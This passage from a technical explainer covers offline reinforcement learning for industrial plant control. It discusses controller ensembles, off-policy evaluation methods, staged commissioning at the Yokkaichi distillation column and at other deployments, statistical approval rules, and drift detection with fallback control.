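where $r$ sets how close two proposals must be to support each other. Suppose five controllers propose changes of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, −0.80 and −0.82 to one setting. With $r = 0.05$, the density is highest at 0.31 (about 2.9) and only about 1.9 at −0.80, so the plant receives 0.31. The average would be −0.14, which no controller proposed and which goes against the majority.

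Duell and Udluft combined the 25 controllers from each of the last 500 epochs into an ensemble, and all 500 ensembles performed reliably on the turbine. In a second test, swinging up a pendulum, no ensemble failed, although some were late or unsteady. Duell and Udluft set $r$ to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so even 0.30 and 0.31 would not have counted as agreeing. The plain average, the median and two other rules worked about as well, so having many controllers seems to have mattered more than how they were combined.

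Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, gives success rates for majority votes on a simpler task, balancing a pole for 3,000 steps. The controllers came from neural fitted Q-iteration on logs of random actions. The table shows how many of 50 attempts succeeded:

| Controller | Log of 50 episodes | Log of 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 20 | 37 |
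| Vote of 20 networks | 37 | 48 |
| Vote of 40 networks of two designs | 45 | 50 |
| The one network of 20 that most often sided with the majority | 32 | 45 |

A vote works when the controllers make different mistakes. If each of 25 controllers chose wrongly 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with 30% if they all made the same mistakes. Controllers that learn from the same log share any mistakes that the log causes. In the boiler example, where operators used extra hot air mainly with wet coal, all 25 would vote against the extra air.

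A vote also doesn't estimate how well the ensemble will control the plant, which the owner will want to know before replacing a working controller.

### Ranking controllers with the system model

The system model can supply such an estimate because it predicts a return for any controller. *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* checked these predictions on controllers from ten training runs of the recurrent control network. It plotted the model's predicted average reward over the next 50 steps against the true reward on the benchmark, and concluded that a controller with a higher predicted reward is likely to perform better.

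The plot included controllers saved after between one and 4,938 epochs of training. It is easy to tell a barely trained controller from a finished one, so the plot may overstate how well the model ranks finished controllers against each other, which is harder. The study gives no correlation coefficient for either group.

Each run of neural fitted Q-iteration produced 200 successive controllers, and using the same model to choose among them avoided the poor ones from late in training. But the conditions were favourable, because the controllers had been trained on the log without the model and so had not adapted to the model's errors, and because the log's random actions covered much of what the controllers might do.

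Ranking is much less reliable when the controllers were trained in the model that scores them. The search has already looked for actions that this model overrates, so scoring the result in the same model repeats the error. In the heated plant from earlier sections, the ranking can even be exactly backwards. The rival model, in which heating cools the plant, fits the original log as well as the true one:

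| Controller | Deviation left after one step in the rival model | On the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| $u_t = 0.2y_t$ | 0% | 100% |
| $u_t = -0.8y_t$ (the old controller) | 50% | 50% |
| $u_t = -1.8y_t$ | 100% | 0% |

The only correct score is the old controller's, which the engineer could have read off the log.

### What a second model can catch

An obvious safeguard is to score the finished controller in a model that was not used to train it. In the earlier search through 1,000 candidates, the winner had a predicted return of 136 and a true return of 107. A second model with independent errors would predict 107 on average, revealing the whole overestimate. If half of the error variance came from the log, both models would share that half, and the second would predict about 122.

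A second model can therefore reveal errors caused by random starting weights, the design of the network or an unlucky sample of the data. It can't reveal errors caused by a hidden confounder, changes to the plant since the data was logged, or actions that nobody tried. The second model also becomes less independent each time engineers use it to choose between controllers. If they pick the best of 1,000 by its scores, the chosen controller's score is inflated again, and a fair estimate needs a third model.

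From 2011, researchers at Siemens studied how badly a learner can misjudge its own controllers, under the name *self-assessment*. The experiments, described in Hans's thesis, used small problems with a limited number of states. From each set of 25 controllers, the learner picked the one it estimated to have the highest value. In an archery task with 300 observations per controller, the pick scored 0.43, compared with 0.39 for a random choice. But in a task where a canoe earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, the pick was worse than a random choice, because some logs happened to contain no falls from near the edge and the controllers trained on them looked best.

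Subtracting three standard deviations of uncertainty from each value raised the archery score to 0.48 and corrected the ranking in the canoe task. In a maze with a trap, however, the method tended to pick poor controllers even with 1,000 or more observations. If a log contained no accidental step into the trap from the neighbouring square, the short route past the trap looked better than the safe detour. A plant log without near-failures could likewise make a risky controller look better than a safe one.

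Hans found no equivalent uncertainty calculation for problems with continuous states, so he changed the evaluator instead. He used *fitted policy evaluation*, now usually called *fitted Q evaluation*. It follows the steps of fitted Q-iteration but replaces the maximum with the action of the controller $\pi$ under evaluation:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s'))$$

The average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the starting situations is then the estimated return. The table shows how strongly different estimates correlated with true performance, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless:

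| Source of the estimate | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Canoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values from the controller's own training | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| New network, same log | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| New network, different log | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Regression trees, same log | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Regression trees, different log | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The controller's own action values were almost useless for judging it. Changing the type of learner usually helped more than changing the data, presumably because trees and neural networks extrapolate differently. An engineer with only one log could therefore try a different type of model before setting aside half of the data for evaluation.

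Even a modest correlation has some practical value. In the canoe task, individual controllers averaged 12.9, an equally weighted vote of ten controllers scored 13.2, and the controller with the highest tree rating scored 14.1. On the pole task with 50 episodes, where the trees were less accurate, the equal vote beat the top-rated controller (0.287 against 0.273). Weighting the votes by the tree ratings beat the equal vote on every task.

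### Estimating the return from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a controller's return from data that other controllers produced. Fitted Q evaluation is one such method, and it is reliable only where the log covers the controller's actions. In the burner example, the log contained only holding, and the network overrated raising by 2 points. Fitted Q evaluation correctly gives 10 for a controller that always holds, but it gives 30 for one that always raises the setting, when the true value is −50.

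**Importance sampling** needs no model and no value function. It reweights the logged runs so that those the new controller would have produced more often count for more. With $\pi$ as the new controller, $\beta$ as the old one, and $G_i$ as the return of run $i$ out of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\right) G_i$$

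The estimate is correct on average if the old probabilities are known and the old controller sometimes took each action that the new one might take. But the product of ratios can become very large or very small in long runs. Suppose the old controller opens or closes a valve with equal probability at each step, while the new one opens it 60% of the time. Each opening has a ratio of 1.2 and each closing a ratio of 0.8. A run of 50 openings gets a weight of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, and a run of 50 closings gets about 0.00001.

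Both runs are extremely rare, but less extreme runs have the same effect on a smaller scale. Over 50 steps, the average squared weight is $1.04^{50}$, or about 7, so 1,000 logged runs are only as useful for evaluating the new controller as about 140 runs of that controller itself. Over 200 steps, they are less useful than a single run. The two controllers in this example barely differ, and a control loop that acts every 30 seconds takes 200 steps in under two hours.

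With deterministic controllers, the ratios are useless from the first step. Wherever the two controllers' rules differ, the new controller would never have taken the logged action. The ratio is then zero, so the run contributes nothing to the estimate, and more data doesn't help. With continuous actions, a deterministic new controller has this problem even if the old one acted at random, because their actions almost never match exactly. An engineer can add artificial noise to the new controller to get usable ratios, but the estimate then describes the noisy controller rather than the original.

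*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) examines the same problem for ranked lists that users click on. Most work in that field tries to reduce the variance of the estimates, but systematic error becomes the main problem when the logging policy is completely deterministic. PID loops are also deterministic, except when people change them. Human operators vary their actions, but nobody knows the probabilities of those actions, so engineers have to estimate $\beta$ as well.

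A newer form of importance sampling avoids multiplying weights from step to step. It weights each logged row by $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, the ratio used in the coverage conditions discussed earlier. These weights have to be learned from the log, and they are undefined for state-action pairs that the log lacks.

**Doubly robust estimates** combine such weights with a fitted value function $\hat Q$:

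$$\hat J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\hat Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right]}_{\text{estimate from the value function}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[w(s,a)\left(r + \gamma \hat Q(s',\pi(s')) - \hat Q(s,a)\right)\right]}_{\text{correction from the logged rewards}}$$

The estimate is correct if either $\hat Q$ or the weights $w$ are right. If $\hat Q$ is right, the inner bracket averages zero, so errors in $w$ do not bias the estimate. If $w$ is right, the correction cancels the error in $\hat Q$. But where the log lacks the new controller's actions, both are likely to be wrong, because $\hat Q$ extrapolates and there is no data for $w$ to reweight.

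### How accurate these methods are

All of these methods except plain importance sampling have their own settings, such as network size and learning rate. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an engineer who uses fitted Q evaluation to tune the controller still needs a way to tune fitted Q evaluation.

The researchers tested the selection methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They built 15 versions with different gravity and 15 with different noise, and treated some of them in turn as the real system. Each method had to use 3,200 logged transitions to choose the version that would best predict the returns of a set of controllers.

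Choosing the model whose simulated next state is closest to the logged one did badly when noise was high, because this method favors models that leave out the noise. Suppose the real plant's noise has a standard deviation of 10. The true model's simulated readings then have a mean squared error of 200 against the logged ones, because both contain noise. A model with the same average prediction but no noise has an error of only 100, so it is chosen even though it wrongly treats the plant as noise-free.

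Noise causes a similar bias when engineers choose between value functions by how well they satisfy the Bellman equation on logged rows. The squared error includes the random scatter in the value of the next state, which favours functions that hardly distinguish between states. Liu and colleagues avoid squaring. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives candidate $Q_i$ the score

$$\max_k \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Q_k(s_t,a_t)\left[Q_i(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma Q_i(s'_t,\pi(s'_t))\right]\right|$$

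and picks the lowest. Random noise in the bracket averages out, while a systematic error that goes along with any of the candidate functions $Q_k$ remains. The method was reliable across the tests. Some others occasionally beat it but failed badly when the real system changed. For most methods, accuracy fell as the log contained less data from the controller under evaluation, so they worked worst where an engineer would need them most.

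van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, replace the functions $Q_k$ with differences between candidates and add a penalty. On the Hopper tests, their method had lower errors than LSTD-Tournament, including with poor coverage. They also ran 220 tests on DeepOPE, a benchmark of simulated robots, with 60 candidate value functions in each. There the differences between their methods and LSTD-Tournament were small compared with the error that all of them had. A better way of choosing can't make up for a set of candidates that are all inaccurate.

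They also tried the learned weights $w$. To keep a few rows from dominating, they capped the weights at 50 and took the fifth root, which reduces a weight of 50 to about 2.2. This introduces a systematic error but reduces variance. In tests where they had ensured that the log overlapped with the new controller's behaviour, the weighted method had lower average errors than LSTD-Tournament and their own unweighted method. Taking the square root instead reduced the errors further in some of these tests when more data were available. But van der Laan and colleagues found that more accurate weights did not consistently lead to more accurate return estimates.

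Both studies measure how far an estimated return is from the true one, not how well the estimates rank controllers. A method that overrates every controller by 50 points still ranks them perfectly. Random errors of 2 points are much smaller, but they make it impossible to separate controllers whose returns differ by 1 point. Neither study used data from a process plant. In 2022, Swazinna and colleagues described offline evaluation and selection as open problems on the Industrial Benchmark.

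### Why a low percentile is more useful than the mean

The Siemens comparison of 2022 reported a tenth percentile instead of an average because there was no reliable way to select a controller. Researchers comparing algorithms can average over many controllers, but a plant gets only one. Suppose a plant's present controller scores −80. Of 20 controllers trained with method A, 17 score −60 and three score −120, while every controller trained with method B scores −72. Method A has the better mean, −69, but a 15% chance of making the plant much worse. Its tenth percentile is −120, compared with −72 for B, so an operator who can't tell good controllers from bad ones before running them has good reason to choose B.

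The mean can also be far from every actual result. If four training runs gave −65 and a fifth gave −243, their mean would be about −101.

A tenth percentile still hides anything that happens to fewer than one controller in ten. In the Siemens comparison, each controller's score was also an average over ten simulated runs, so a controller that did badly in only one run could look acceptable. If one bad run would damage the plant, the worst run or the share of runs that cross a safety limit is a more relevant measure.

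Swazinna and colleagues could calculate their percentiles because they had the true benchmark. An engineer who has only a log can run each controller from many logged situations in several separately trained models and compare the low percentiles of the predicted returns. This reveals controllers that do well only in one model or from easy starting points. The percentiles will still be too optimistic if all the models share an error.

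## Putting the controller on the plant and learning from what follows

Models trained on the same log can share errors that comparing them cannot reveal, and some of these errors appear only once the controller runs the plant. Engineers therefore hand over control in stages, so that a person can stop the earliest mistakes. The best-documented example is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from similar hydrocarbons. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The controller came from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems.

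### Staged commissioning at Yokkaichi

Automatic loops already ran much of this plant, but operators still adjusted two valves on the column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The team chose this column because it did not want to replace loops that already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by Yokogawa.

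The project took 18 months, according to Yokogawa (2022). Engineers trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator, using an algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). They then ran it on past operating data to see whether its choices were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the check with live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the proposed actions. If a choice was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

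For six months, operators read the controller's recommended settings and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself. Rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time. The two companies had also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

Each stage tests something that the previous one can't:

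| Stage | Who moves the valves | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nobody | Unstable control and poor compromises | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Past data | The operators of the time | Strange choices in situations that really occurred | How the plant would have responded to those choices |
| Advice | Operators | The plant's response to accepted advice | The response to rejected advice |
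| Direct control | The controller | Effects that build up over days and seasons | Rare events that have not happened yet |

The six-month advice stage tests long sequences of decisions less thoroughly than its length suggests, because operators can reject the controller's advice. If they accepted 90% of it, independently each time, only about 35% of ten-decision sequences would consist entirely of the controller's choices. At one decision every 15 minutes, such a sequence lasts two and a half hours, and some errors take longer than that to build up.

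The controller began running the plant directly on 17 January 2022 and continued for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Engineers modified the plant during a scheduled shutdown, but the same controller could stay in use when the test resumed. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation over almost a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. By September 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Control Global.

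Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 Yokogawa release, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. For example, if maintaining the level had taken half of the column's steam, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 20%.

The long run is more informative than the 35 days. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover are compatible with a true rate of up to one every 12 days, assuming that the hours are independent. Four years of continuous running without a takeover would lower that limit to about one every 16 months. But the record comes from the two companies, and their statement that there were "no problems related to the model" does not rule out takeovers for other reasons.

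This controller relied on more than a log. The 2022 release describes a simulator generated from the plant's design information, while the 2026 account describes one built using actual plant data. Both may be true, because engineers often build a simulator from design equations and then adjust it to measurements. Unlike a log, design equations also cover untried valve positions. Yokkaichi is therefore good evidence that a simulator can replace exploration on the plant, but weak evidence that a purely learned model can.

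### DeepThermal and its learned simulator

DeepThermal, the combustion control system for Chinese coal plants, is a closer test of a learned model. Zhan and colleagues thought it impossible to build an accurate physics simulator of such a plant, so they fitted a recurrent network to one or two years of its operating log. At one row every 20 to 30 seconds, the log came to one to two million rows. They left out older data because the equipment had since changed and worn. By merging similar variables, they reduced more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables to 100–170 measurements and 30–50 actions.

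The network's parts follow the order of the process. The coal mill model passes its internal state to the furnace model, which passes its own to the steam circuit model. In training, the network used 20 past steps to forecast the next ten, or about three to five minutes. As training went on, its own predictions increasingly replaced logged values as inputs, so that it learned to handle its own errors.

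The simulator had lower errors than four standard forecasting methods, although the published error labels can't be right. For the best models, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible. The root-mean-square figures may actually be mean squared errors, which would rank the methods in the same order.

The learning algorithm, called MORE, guards against model errors with two filters. It adds small random changes to the model's inputs and discards simulated steps where the prediction reacts strongly. For the remaining steps, a second network estimates a score $p$ for how common the combination of situation and action is in the log. If $p$ is below a threshold $l$, the algorithm reduces the reward:

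$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l - p)}$$

The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. With $\kappa = 5$, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. A separate value function tracks violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature, and training keeps their expected total below a set level, though individual violations can still occur.

Four power stations installed the system, but the controller did not move any valves in the published tests. A screen showed each current setting above the recommended one, with a colour for the size of the difference, and the operators made the changes. Tests at two of the stations lasted between one and about two hours each:

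| Power station | Load | Largest rise in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

These gains would be valuable if they lasted. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half-point gain in efficiency saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the table compares the highest value during each test with the value at the start, which exaggerates the effect. Even if efficiency did not change, the highest of 60 readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 points would typically be 0.23 points above the average.

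Other measurements suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, and in the 300 MW test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But the coal could have changed during a test, or the operators could have paid more attention than usual. A fairer test would switch the advice on and off at random times over several weeks and compare the averages.

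DeepThermal shows that a model learned from logs can produce advice that operators are willing to follow, with promising short-term results. Its tests were equivalent to the advice stage at Yokkaichi, so they don't show how the controller would perform without an operator filtering its choices.

### Gas processing, turbines and data centres

Yokogawa has since used its algorithm on a larger process at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several coordinated controllers there run the unit that uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) again trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. In the initial results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and operators intervened less often. These figures may change, because the detailed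 evaluation was still under way when they were reported. Each controller's actions can also disturb the part of the process that another controls, a difficulty that did not arise with the two valves at Yokkaichi.

The technology is now moving into standard products. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM, the company's plant control system, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. Sales began on 19 November 2026. Built-in support should make learned controllers easier to install, but each plant will still need its own model and commissioning.

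Siemens did much of the early research on learning from logs, but its evidence from working turbines consists mainly of plans and product claims. In early 2017, Siemens was installing GT-ACO (Gas Turbine Autonomous Control Optimizer) at a customer in Asia and preparing tests on its large H-class turbines. A Siemens announcement also describes a self-learning controller for DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility. Siemens and DEWA had monitored ten turbines over several months and planned to put the controller into commercial operation by the end of 2017. *Autonomous tuning and firing temperature control variable engine operating conditions* (2018), a conference abstract, presents GT-ACO as a platform for optimising various turbine control functions.

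The current product, GT Auto Tuner, adjusts the turbine without an operator entering the settings. Siemens Energy lists about 10% lower nitrogen oxide output and less seasonal retuning among its benefits. It credits the field results to both AI and a better estimate of turbine inlet temperature, so the learned policy's share of the benefit is unclear. Siemens clearly turned the research method into a commercial product, but a published comparison with and without the learned policy would be much stronger evidence of the policy's benefit.

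The main evidence for offline learning in data-centre cooling is still the 14–21% energy saving that the 2026 digital-twin study cites. The cooling controllers from Google and from Luo and colleagues relied largely on new data gathered on the live equipment.

### What each deployment adds to the log

Running a new controller produces a new log, even if the controller never explores. In the heated plant from earlier sections, data from two different control rules are enough to distinguish the true model from the rival in which heating cools the plant. A modest change of controller can therefore give the next model information that years of data from the old controller could not.

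One new controller still produces only one new pattern of behaviour. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, therefore deploy several controllers that differ on purpose:

1. Fit a plant model to all the data collected so far.
2. Use the model to train ten controllers together.
3. Run each controller on the plant for 200 steps without any learning, and add the results to the log.
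4. Return to the first step.

In one version, training minimises

$$-\,\text{predicted return} \;+\; \alpha_s\,\overline{\max\left(\delta - \ell(s,a),\,0\right)} \;-\; \alpha_d \min_{k \ne k'} D(T_k, T_{k'})$$

The middle term is for safety and is averaged over all simulated steps. The score $\ell$ measures how typical an action is of the log, from 0 to 1. For a single setting $a$, it is $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^2/\sigma^2\right)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the setting's logged values in that situation. The term penalizes an action only when $\ell$ is below $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$, actions up to about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean receive no penalty.

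The last term rewards diversity. $D$ is the average distance between the simulated runs $T_k$ and $T_{k'}$ of two controllers, and the term uses only the closest pair. If it used the average over all pairs, one outlier could make the term large even when the other controllers were alike. Three controllers at positions 0, 0 and 30 have an average distance of 20, compared with about 13 for controllers at 0, 10 and 20, even though two of the first three are at the same position. The diversity term leaves out one of the ten controllers, so that one is always trained only for return and safety.

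Najib and colleagues ran two tests on the Industrial Benchmark. In the first, the initial log came from random actions with all three steerings kept between 30 and 70, and the controllers were built so that they could not leave that range. This is possible because each action changes a steering by a known amount. In the second test, the initial log came from a controller that moved the steerings towards 50, with 33% randomness, and training used the safety term above. The table shows average costs, so lower is better:

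| Round | Fixed range, no diversity | Fixed range, diversity | Safety term, no diversity | Safety term, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial log | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 198.7 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 | 197.4 | 197.0 |
| 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 | 196.8 | 194.0 |
| 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 | | |

Round 1 is ordinary offline learning from a fixed log. In the fixed-range test, it reduced the cost by about 13 points, and the next three rounds reduced it by a further 15 points without diversity and 22 with diversity. The new data therefore contributed at least as much improvement as the initial log. In the other test, nearly all the improvement came in round 1.

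The case for diversity itself is weaker. The final difference of 6.2 points in the fixed-range test is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Diversity did make the results more consistent, with a standard error of 1.2 instead of 4.8 in the last round of that test, and 1.4 instead of 15.2 in the other test. The table also covers only the controller without the diversity term. A plant owner would have to run the other nine too, and their costs could be higher.

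Another weakness of the safety term is that it becomes more permissive as the log becomes more varied. If diverse controllers double the standard deviation of a logged action from 2 to 4 points, the penalty-free range grows from about 2.4 to 4.7 points on either side of the mean. The next controllers can then take more extreme actions, which can widen the range again. The term does not check whether earlier actions brought the plant closer to damage. A fixed range avoids this expansion, but someone must know the safe limits in advance, as with the bounded random moves in Google's data centre.

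### A statistical rule for approving a controller

Someone has to approve each new controller before it runs. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes: deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional PID or model predictive controller.

Engineers begin with a "contract" that lists the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and the probability of each. They then test the controller in a simulator and score each run on limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time. A run fails if its score drops below 0.8, and a controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions.

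Most conditions are clearly easy or clearly too hard for a given controller, so testing them at random is wasteful. DEPLOY-RL fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and next tests the condition $x$ with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -\left|\mu(x) - 0.8\right| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $w$ a weight for how likely the condition is under the contract. The search therefore concentrates on the boundary between passing and failing, particularly in conditions that the plant is likely to meet. It took 152 simulated runs on average, compared with 185 for a boundary search that ignores the contract and 320 for a method based on an ensemble. Most of the saving thus comes from looking near the boundary at all.

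A neural network turns these results into an estimated risk $\hat p$. The rule adds a margin $q$, calculated from the network's errors on 500 other controllers whose true results are known. It approves the controller if $\hat p + q$ is at most 0.05, rejects it if $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains. With a margin of 0.02, it would approve a controller with an estimated risk of 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.08.

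If the new controller comes from the same kind of training as the other 500, the probability that it is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. The share of approved controllers that are unsafe can be higher. If the rule approved only one controller in five, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the bound. The guarantee fails if engineers submit only the best of many candidates, because that controller is not comparable to the others.

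The rule did better than the bound in simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the next best method, and it gave a definite result for 88.6% of controllers.

All of this happens in simulation. Calibration alone takes 250,000 runs, 500 for each of the 500 comparison controllers, which no plant could provide. When the real conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. A simulator learned from an uninformative log could do more damage than such a mismatch. If the rival model of the heated plant were used as the simulator, the rule might approve a controller that works only because the model gets the effect of heating backwards. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking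 the simulator against the plant and first running the controller in "shadow mode", where it calculates actions without sending them.

### Learning continuously on the plant

The controller can instead keep learning while it runs. RLTune, a product from the company RLCore, does this for water and wastewater treatment, alongside a plant's existing controls. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, the June 2026 launch announcement, claims savings of 15–25% in chemicals and energy. This is a vendor's figure, and it does not separate the benefit of continual learning from the benefit of better control in general.

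The argument for continual learning is that plants change, so a model fitted to last year's log may be wrong after a shift in the incoming water, a new pump or a dry summer. A controller that learns on the plant also collects data in the conditions its own actions produce, which a fixed log may not cover. It can correct errors that offline training leaves, as a single live trial did in the burner example.

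The reward for that trial was −5 instead of 1. Continual learning is therefore most attractive where a single bad action does little harm and can be reversed. On a turbine that can reach a state from which it cannot recover while its readings still look good, continual learning would need something like the backup policy and safety function of the 2008 exploration scheme.

A controller that keeps learning on the plant is also harder to approve. ENEOS Materials used the same controller for years, so the controller's record of safe operation kept growing. A controller that updates itself every night is no longer quite the one that passed the tests, and its past operation is weaker evidence that the next version will be safe. The limits and interlocks around it have to work whatever it learns.

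Less obviously, continual learning can run out of useful data as it succeeds. Suppose a learner on the heated plant finds the best rule, $u_t = -1.8y_t$, and then follows it exactly. The new data again lie on a single line, and every model of the form

$$y_{t+1} = (0.9 - 1.8\gamma)\,y_t + (0.5 - \gamma)\,u_t$$

fits them equally well. If the learner gradually discards old data to keep up with changes, it also loses the data that told it which way heating works. It has to keep making small test moves, and so keep exploring a little, for as long as it learns.

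With DeepThermal, engineers can collect the new operating data every few months and retrain the controller offline. The controller adapts more slowly than it would if it learned continuously, but engineers can test each new version before operators see its advice. Engineers should record both the advice and the settings that operators entered. If operators tend to reject advice when they notice something missing from the log, such as wet coal, the accepted advice will look better or worse than it really is.

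### Noticing drift and handing back control

A fall in reward is the most obvious sign that a plant has drifted from its model, but it can appear late and have other causes, such as the weather. Prediction errors are often more sensitive. Suppose the heated plant runs under its best rule, and dirt on the heater reduces the effect of heating from 0.5 to 0.4. Apart from new disturbances, each deviation should disappear after one step, but now 18% of it remains.

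The variance of the temperature rises by only about 3%. Detecting this at three standard errors takes about 16,000 steps, or five and a half days at one step every 30 seconds. The correlation between successive deviations rises from 0 to 0.18, which takes about 280 steps, or less than two and a half hours, to detect at the same threshold. An engineer who monitors whether the model's errors are still random would therefore notice the problem days before one who monitors the quality of control.

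This check does not identify the cause, and it can miss slow sensor drift, which would hardly change the model's errors. The Yokkaichi controller still worked after the plant was modified, which is encouraging, but this result covers only those modifications.

Once engineers suspect drift, the plant needs a fallback controller. DEPLOY-RL's design switches to the conventional controller within one control cycle, but that is fast enough only if the plant can still recover. In BurnSim, a trigger based on poor results would come too late, so the trigger has to be based on the predicted chance of recovery, with some margin for model error.

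The switch can also disturb the plant. If the idle PID controller would set a valve to 40% while the learned controller has it at 65%, an abrupt switch moves the valve 25 percentage points at once. Control engineers usually prevent this by continually adjusting the idle controller's integral term so that its output matches the current valve position.

At Yokkaichi, the fallback is a human operator, because no earlier automatic controller had been able to do the job. After more than four years of automatic operation, fewer operators will have recent practice in adjusting those two valves every 15 minutes. Occasional shifts under manual control would preserve the skill and add some variety to the log.
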